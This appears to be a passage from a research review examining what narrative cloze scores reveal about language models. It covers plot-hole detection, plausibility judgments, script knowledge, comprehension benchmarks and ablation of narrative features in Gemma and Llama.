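A single outcome is also a harsh test of a forecast, because a sensible forecaster who predicts an event with a 70% chance of happening will be wrong 30% of the time. Asking for several answers, or for probabilities, reduces this problem. One of the data sets used in *Scattered Hypothesis Generation* allows more than one valid answer to a question, and the system proposes many hypotheses. But a longer list is more likely to include the right event by luck, as with recall at 50 in the ranking tests, so a tester would have to limit the number of answers or penalize wrong ones. A historian with ten candidates for 1938 must still choose among them or leave the year blank.

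### Scoring only contradictions

The least ambitious option is to check only whether the rest of the story rules an answer out, not whether the answer is right. This test would accept Clara's marriage and the move to Chicago, and reject the pneumonia. For real gaps, consistency with the story may be the only property that a reader can check from the documents alone.

Detecting contradictions is itself difficult. Gurung, Whitammer and Lapata used Flawed Fictions, a set of 414 short stories, some with plot holes that language models inserted and people checked. In one, a girl with no bed to sleep in later returns to her small bed. A system must say whether each story has a plot hole. Guessing scores 50%, Qwen2.5-32B scored about 53%, and the reasoning model o3-mini 63%. After training on the task, a much smaller Qwen model went from 57% to 89%. It may have learned to follow stories more carefully,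 or to recognise the kind of plot hole that a language model inserts, much as classifiers learned to spot the wrong endings in the Story Cloze Test.

Even with a perfect contradiction detector, the test would be poor, because an answer can avoid contradiction by saying almost nothing. "Her brother helped her" contradicts nothing in Lena's story, and "Clara went on with her life" would fit any year before her death. The tester could require a named action, place and person, or subtract points for answers that would fit equally well in other people's timelines. Both rules would encourage more specific claims, but for a real gap the tester cannot use the documents to check which of those claims are true.

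## What a cloze score shows about narrative understanding

Even with perfect scoring, a tester would learn only whether an answer is good, not how the model arrived at it. A model can get a high cloze score by learning which words and events are common in text, by learning how situations such as a restaurant meal usually go, or by keeping track of the people and events in the story it has just read.

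### Three explanations of a high score

de Langis, Öncel and colleagues (2025), in *Mary, the Cheeseburger-Eating Vegetarian*, tested models on stories such as one about a vegetarian called Mary who orders a cheeseburger. Mary can also serve for an invented cloze item: "Mary is a vegetarian. She and a friend sit down in a diner and read the menu. ___ The waiter writes it down."

| What the model relies on | Its likely answer | Evidence that would support this explanation |
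|---|---|---|
| Text statistics | "Mary said something to her friend." | it fails when the right answer is rare or uses words unrelated to the context |
| Script knowledge | "Mary ordered a cheeseburger." | it can write out the steps of a restaurant visit, and it predicts best in routine stories |
| A representation of this story | "Mary ordered the vegetable soup." | its answer changes if the opening sentence makes Mary a meat-eater |

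Narrative understanding and text statistics overlap as explanations of a cloze score. A model that predicted text perfectly would also get Mary's order right, because writers usually keep their characters consistent. Text statistics are a rival explanation only if the term refers to shallow patterns, such as the frequency of "said" in news or the gloomier tone of wrong endings in the Story Cloze Test.

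Most cloze items cannot separate word co-occurrence, knowledge of the script and understanding of what happened, because all three usually favor the same answer. After an arrest and a charge, for example, "convicted" is a word that often appears nearby, the next step in the script and usually what happened. Researchers have to build items in which these cues conflict, or test for the same knowledge in another way.

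### Impossible events and unlikely ones

A model with event knowledge should assign a higher probability to an unusual event than to an impossible one. *Event knowledge in large language models* found that, overall, models gave impossible sentences, such as one in which a laptop buys a teacher, lower probabilities than merely implausible ones.

*Not quite Sherlock Holmes* made the comparison harder by also varying how closely the last word is related to the rest of the sentence. One item, for example, compared different endings for "The cure for the disease was discovered by the".

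| Last word | Possible? | Typical? | Related to the context? |
|---|---|---|---|
| doctor | yes | yes | yes |
| guest | yes | no | no |
| medication | no | no | yes |
| stamp | no | no | no |

The test covered 35 models trained only to predict text, not to follow instructions. Each English comparison had 154 pairs of sentences. The models did well when the choice was between "doctor" and "stamp". When it was between "guest" and "medication", every model gave the impossible sentence the higher probability at least half the time. The pattern was the same in Mandarin, with 57 pairs.

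The researchers also tested a family of ten models with between 14 million and 12 billion parameters, at many points during training. On the other comparisons, the models generally improved with training and the largest scored best by the end, but on "guest" against "medication", no model of any size rose above chance.

This result is directly relevant to the multiple-choice narrative cloze, where a system can often reject random distractors by topic alone, the same cue that misleads models about the medication. But the result comes from a test of only one kind of impossibility, in which a lifeless thing does something only a living being could do.

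Probabilities may also understate what a model has learned. *Is This Just Fantasy?* (2025) found that models' internal representations separate categories such as improbable and impossible better than their output probabilities do, and reflect how people sort the same events. Training models to follow instructions does not close the gap. In *Log Probabilities Are a Reliable Estimate of Semantic Plausibility* (2024), instruction-trained models did about as well as or slightly worse than their base versions in all but one comparison.

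In *Shades of Zero* (2025), people could tell impossible events from inconceivable ones, even though they rated both as having almost no chance of happening. They do not seem to make this distinction by likelihood alone, so a cloze test that only ranks events by likelihood would miss it, even in a person.

### Readers guessing what comes next

If readers use script knowledge, a program that has it should guess more like a reader than one without it. *Modeling Semantic Expectation* (Modi, Titov and colleagues, 2017) tested this with a cloze variant that hides a person or thing instead of an event. It used the InScript stories, which describe everyday activities such as taking a bath or riding a bus. Crowd workers read a story up to a gap and guessed who or what the writer would mention next. They made 20 guesses for each of 3,346 gaps.

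In one story, the writer cleans the bathtub and then plugs something, which workers had to guess. Of the 20 workers, 14 guessed the bathtub, five guessed the drain and one guessed the person taking the bath. The original text said "the tub". The drain is also a good answer, but the text had not yet mentioned it, so a reader could only guess it by knowing about baths.

The researchers then compared three programs. The simplest used only surface information, such as how recently and how often the story had mentioned each candidate. The second added how well each candidate suits the verb, since people are more likely to rub soap than a bathroom. The third added script knowledge, learned from other stories about the same activities. This covered which participants usually fill each role and which pairs of actions tend to involve the same thing, such as rubbing something and then rinsing it.

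| Predictor | Matches the original text | Perplexity | Matches people's guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surface information | 31.3% | 23.2 | 34.5% |
| Surface information and fit with the verb | 49.5% | 7.1 | 38.4% |
| The same, plus script knowledge | 62.6% | 3.9 | 52.9% |
| People | 73.6% | 2.3 | – |

Adding information about fit with the verb raised the program's accuracy by 18 points but its agreement with people's guesses by only four. Adding script knowledge raised accuracy by 13 points and agreement by more than 14. Script knowledge therefore made the program's guesses more like people's, even where people guessed wrong. A score against the original text does not measure that similarity.

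The experiment's design favoured scripts. The writers were told to describe the activity as if to a child, so they included the mundane steps that most writers leave out. The programs also received hand-made labels showing who or what each earlier phrase referred to. The result shows that scripts help predict routine stories, but it may not hold for newspaper articles.

The human score is also a useful reference point, because readers were wrong about a quarter of the time even in these simple stories. In the stories about flying, the script program scored 61.3% and people 62.0%, so the program could have gained almost nothing by being more like a reader. A model that scored far above people on such a test would probably be using something other than the story. *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (2025) warns that large models' predictions may draw on much larger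 long-term and short-term memories than people have. Such an advantage can also come from having seen the text in training, which the audit for *Critical Confabulation* tried to rule out.

Recent models can come close to people in judging events, as GPT-5.1 did in the ratings by Baghel and colleagues. But a rater may be able to recognise a plausible event without being able to predict one.

### Writing the script itself

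A more direct test of script knowledge is to ask a model to write the script. Sancheti and Rudinger (2021), in *What do Large Language Models Learn about Scripts?*, used this test because they thought cloze tests suited language models too well. They asked three pretrained models to list the steps of baking a cake, using 16 different prompts. BART and T5 produced nothing usable. GPT-2 wrote lists with missing, repeated and misplaced steps, including one in which the cake is served before it is baked.

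The researchers then trained GPT-2 on 100 descriptions of each of 40 everyday situations, and used classifiers to delete irrelevant or repeated steps and correct the order. On 14 new situations, they judged 77.1% of the steps relevant and 83.0% of neighbouring steps correctly ordered, but the output often left out important steps.

Some of the mistakes look like word association. For surfing the internet, the system generated the steps of renting a surfboard, getting in the car and going surfing. For attending a wedding, it generated sending out the invitations. These steps come from real scripts, but the system had picked the wrong script because of a shared word. Someone who used only BLEU might have missed these mistakes, because BLEU had no statistically significant correlation with the researchers' judgments.

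A model could fail here and still score well on the cloze. Language models had outperformed event-counting programs on it since 2015, and GPT-2 was far stronger than those earlier language models. But Sancheti and Rudinger did not give GPT-2 a cloze test, so the evidence compares different kinds of model and does not show a single model doing well on the cloze and failing here.

Sakaguchi, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2021) had already reported more success with a larger collection of scripts in *proScript*. They collected 6,400 scripts from crowd workers and used them to train models that wrote good scripts for many everyday situations. Like the original narrative chains, these scripts were only partially ordered, because the order of some steps doesn't matter. A baker, for example, can mix either the wet or the dry ingredients first. Writing an ordinary list of steps would be a poor test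 of 2026 models, which were trained on far more text.

### When events depart from the script

A model with good script knowledge can fail in the opposite way, by describing what usually happens instead of what did happen. *What Happens When* (2025) tested this with two collections of instructional videos. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and a Gemini model watched videos of three to six events and were asked to list the events in order, first with the original videos and then with the events shuffled. By the paper's measure, every model favoured the usual order over the one shown more than 78% of the time in both collections.

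These models have learned the script well enough to reconstruct it, so on an ordinary video they would score as if they had used the footage. Part of the problem may be poor visual recognition. A model that can't make out a clip does well to fall back on what usually happens, so the same test on written stories might give a lower figure. People do something similar. Bower and colleagues found that readers tended to recall scrambled actions in their usual order, but those readers were working from memory, while the models had access to the video.

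de Langis and colleagues ran a comparable test on written stories. They used 25 pairs of stories, 18 of them from psychological experiments on reading. The two stories in a pair are identical except for a passage in the middle, which makes a later sentence either fit or clash. Mary's order of a cheeseburger is odd only if the passage makes her a vegetarian. The changed passage comes earlier, so the later sentence itself can't give the answer away, unlike the wrong endings in the Story Cloze Test.

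All the models gave the clashing sentence a lower probability. The researchers also trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to detect the clash. The probes were right about 80% of the time at the end of the clashing sentence, but by the end of the story, the accuracy of probes on the smaller models was close to chance.

The models did much worse when asked to rate the stories' coherence from 1 to 7. Qwen2.5-7B gave the coherent stories an average of 6.63 and the incoherent ones 6.61. The largest gap for any of the six models was 1.66 points, and the two models that reason before answering were not consistently better. These models therefore appear to notice the contradiction when scored by probability, but mostly not when asked.

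The models were also more sensitive to events that clashed with the setting, such as wearing faded jeans to a formal restaurant, than to events that clashed with a character's traits. Human readers showed no such difference. This pattern would be expected if the models rely on general knowledge of situations and represent the particular character less well. The evidence is thin, with ten pairs of one kind and 15 of the other, and the models are small or old by the standards of late 2026.

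### Right answers from the wrong sentences

Comprehension tests outside the cloze tradition offer another way to check what a cloze score measures. *SCOP* (Xiao, Liang and colleagues, 2025) divides reading into five skills: finding one relevant sentence, finding several, connecting sentences, organising a document and picking out its main points. It tests the third skill with a sentence cloze, in which a model fills the blanks in a document from a list of sentences. The table gives results for four 2024 models on narrative texts, which include news in *SCOP*. An answer counted as correct only if every part was right.

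| Model | Fills the blanks | Finds all the supporting sentences | Places the subheadings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-72B | 72.5% | 37.3% | 13.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 69.1% | 31.6% | 43.5% |
| GPT-4o | 58.7% | 37.5% | 27.8% |
| Llama 3.1-70B | 38.9% | 46.1% | 25.9% |

Across the four models, the cloze score clearly did not predict the other skills, though four is too few to establish a general pattern. Qwen2 was best at the cloze and worst at placing subheadings. Llama was by far the worst at the cloze but the best at finding the sentences needed to answer a question, and it also did best on both sets of encyclopedic texts.

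Xiao and colleagues also counted how often a model answered a question correctly while citing the wrong sentences. This happened in 2% to 5% of cases for questions that need one sentence and 13% to 23% for questions that need several. They take this as a sign that models use shortcuts. The figures probably overstate the problem, because software chose many of the supporting sentences and a model that cited one sentence too many would count as wrong. But giving the models the right sentences improved their answers, so finding them is part of the task.

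Before the test, the researchers discarded 33,827 of 37,023 samples, most of them because GPT-4o or Llama could answer without the document. This suggests that some comprehension tests require little reading. However, part of the filter put the answer into a yes-or-no question and dropped the item if either model answered yes, so a model that tended to agree would have caused the filter to drop many questions the model could not otherwise have answered.

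### Removing narrative features from a model

In all of these tests, researchers infer what a model uses from its answers or its activity. In the October 2026 paper *Interpreting Narrative Mechanisms in Language Models*, Liu and colleagues instead removed model components that respond to stories and measured what the models could no longer do.

One study used about 13,500 short passages from 18 genres, including fables, memoirs, legal texts and scientific abstracts. Language models rated each passage from 1 to 5 for agency (how far it follows someone doing something), sequence of events, and world building. A passage's narrativity is the average of these ratings. On another 394 passages, the models' ratings agreed closely with human ratings.

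Liu and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, separate networks that break a model's internal activity down into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at once. They selected every feature whose activity correlated at 0.5 or higher with narrativity. This gave 2,529 features in Gemma 2 and 1,211 in Llama 3.1, less than 1% of the total in each case. To remove a feature, they subtracted its contribution at every word. As a control, they removed the same number of randomly chosen features, repeated this ten times and averaged the results.

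Removing the selected features made the models worse at predicting the next word, especially in more narrative text. The correlation between how narrative a text was and how much prediction worsened was 0.86 for Gemma and 0.84 for Llama, but close to zero when random features were removed instead. Removing the selected features also made the models' own stories less narrative. Three of the researchers compared 90 pairs of Llama's stories without knowing which features had been removed, and in 78 pairs the majority judged the story written after random removal more narrative.

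The next table gives the effect on six benchmarks, in percentage points. Each figure is the change after removing the narrative features minus the change after random removal, with a margin of error of at most 2.5 points.

| Benchmark | Task | Gemma 2 | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| XStoryCloze, English | choose a story's ending | −9.1 | −6.4 |
| XStoryCloze, Russian | the same | −7.6 | −0.7 |
| XStoryCloze, Chinese | the same | −5.0 | +0.2 |
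| XStoryCloze, Hindi | the same | −5.3 | −1.2 |
| CosmosQA | infer unstated causes and effects in blog stories | −2.8 | −1.6 |
| OpenBookQA | answer school science questions | +2.6 | −0.3 |
| TruthfulQA | prefer the truth to common misconceptions | +2.8 | +2.5 |
| FaithDial | prefer replies faithful to supplied facts | −2.0 | −0.7 |
| BEGIN | prefer replies that a source supports | +0.5 | +0.5 |

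The results are clearest on the English stories, where narrative features help the models choose an ending and removing them hurts performance more than removing random features. On the science questions, which were meant to show that the damage is specific to stories, removing narrative features hurt no more than removing random ones. The last three benchmarks tested whether narrative features also encourage models to make things up, and the results were mixed.

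Both models still scored far above the 50% expected from guessing after the removal. Before subtracting the effect of random removal, Gemma fell from 82.7% to 71.1% in English and Llama from 85.0% to 77.9%. Some of the remaining accuracy may come from patterns in the endings, which a classifier can use without reading the story. Liu and colleagues did not test the models on the endings alone, so the drop might also reflect a loss of skill in judging endings.

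The selection of features also favoured the result. The passages included 976 stories from ROCStories, the collection behind the Story Cloze Test. Within ROCStories, the features' activity correlated only weakly with narrativity, at about 0.14 for Gemma and 0.18 for Llama. The features seem to distinguish stories from legal judgments better than they distinguish one story from another. Some respond mainly to punctuation and the ends of sentences.

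The random controls matched the number of features but not how strongly they activate or where in the model they sit. Features selected for being active on stories tend to be very active on a story test, so removing them removes more activation than removing random ones. They are probably much less active on science questions, which may be why those scores hardly changed. A stricter control would remove features that are equally active on stories but unrelated to narrativity.

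Liu and colleagues say it is circular to use narrative tasks to show that narrative representations help with making sense of things. The experiment supports the claim that these models have internal features for story-like text and use them when choosing English endings, but it does not show that the features record who did what in a particular story. Researchers could test this by taking the features active after "Mary is a vegetarian", inserting them into a version of the story where she eats meat, and checking whether the model changes what she orders.

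Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, came closer to the level of single events. They had four open models write 500 stories each and another model mark 23,355 events in them. Each event was a change within a character, between characters or in the world around them, or a mixture. Probes of the models' internal activity at the end of one event predicted the types of at least the next four events better than the base rate. But programs given only the text so far did about as well for the second event ahead and those after it, so the internal activity gave a clear advantage only for the next event.

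Jung and colleagues also pushed the activity of the model OLMo towards changes between characters. At high strengths its stories contained more such events, and pushing the other way gave fewer, with some loss of quality. The same method did not work on Gemma 4. The probes predicted what a model was about to write itself, which is easier than recovering an event that a human author chose. They also predicted only the event's type, which is not enough for a cloze answer, because a wedding and a quarrel are both changes between characters.
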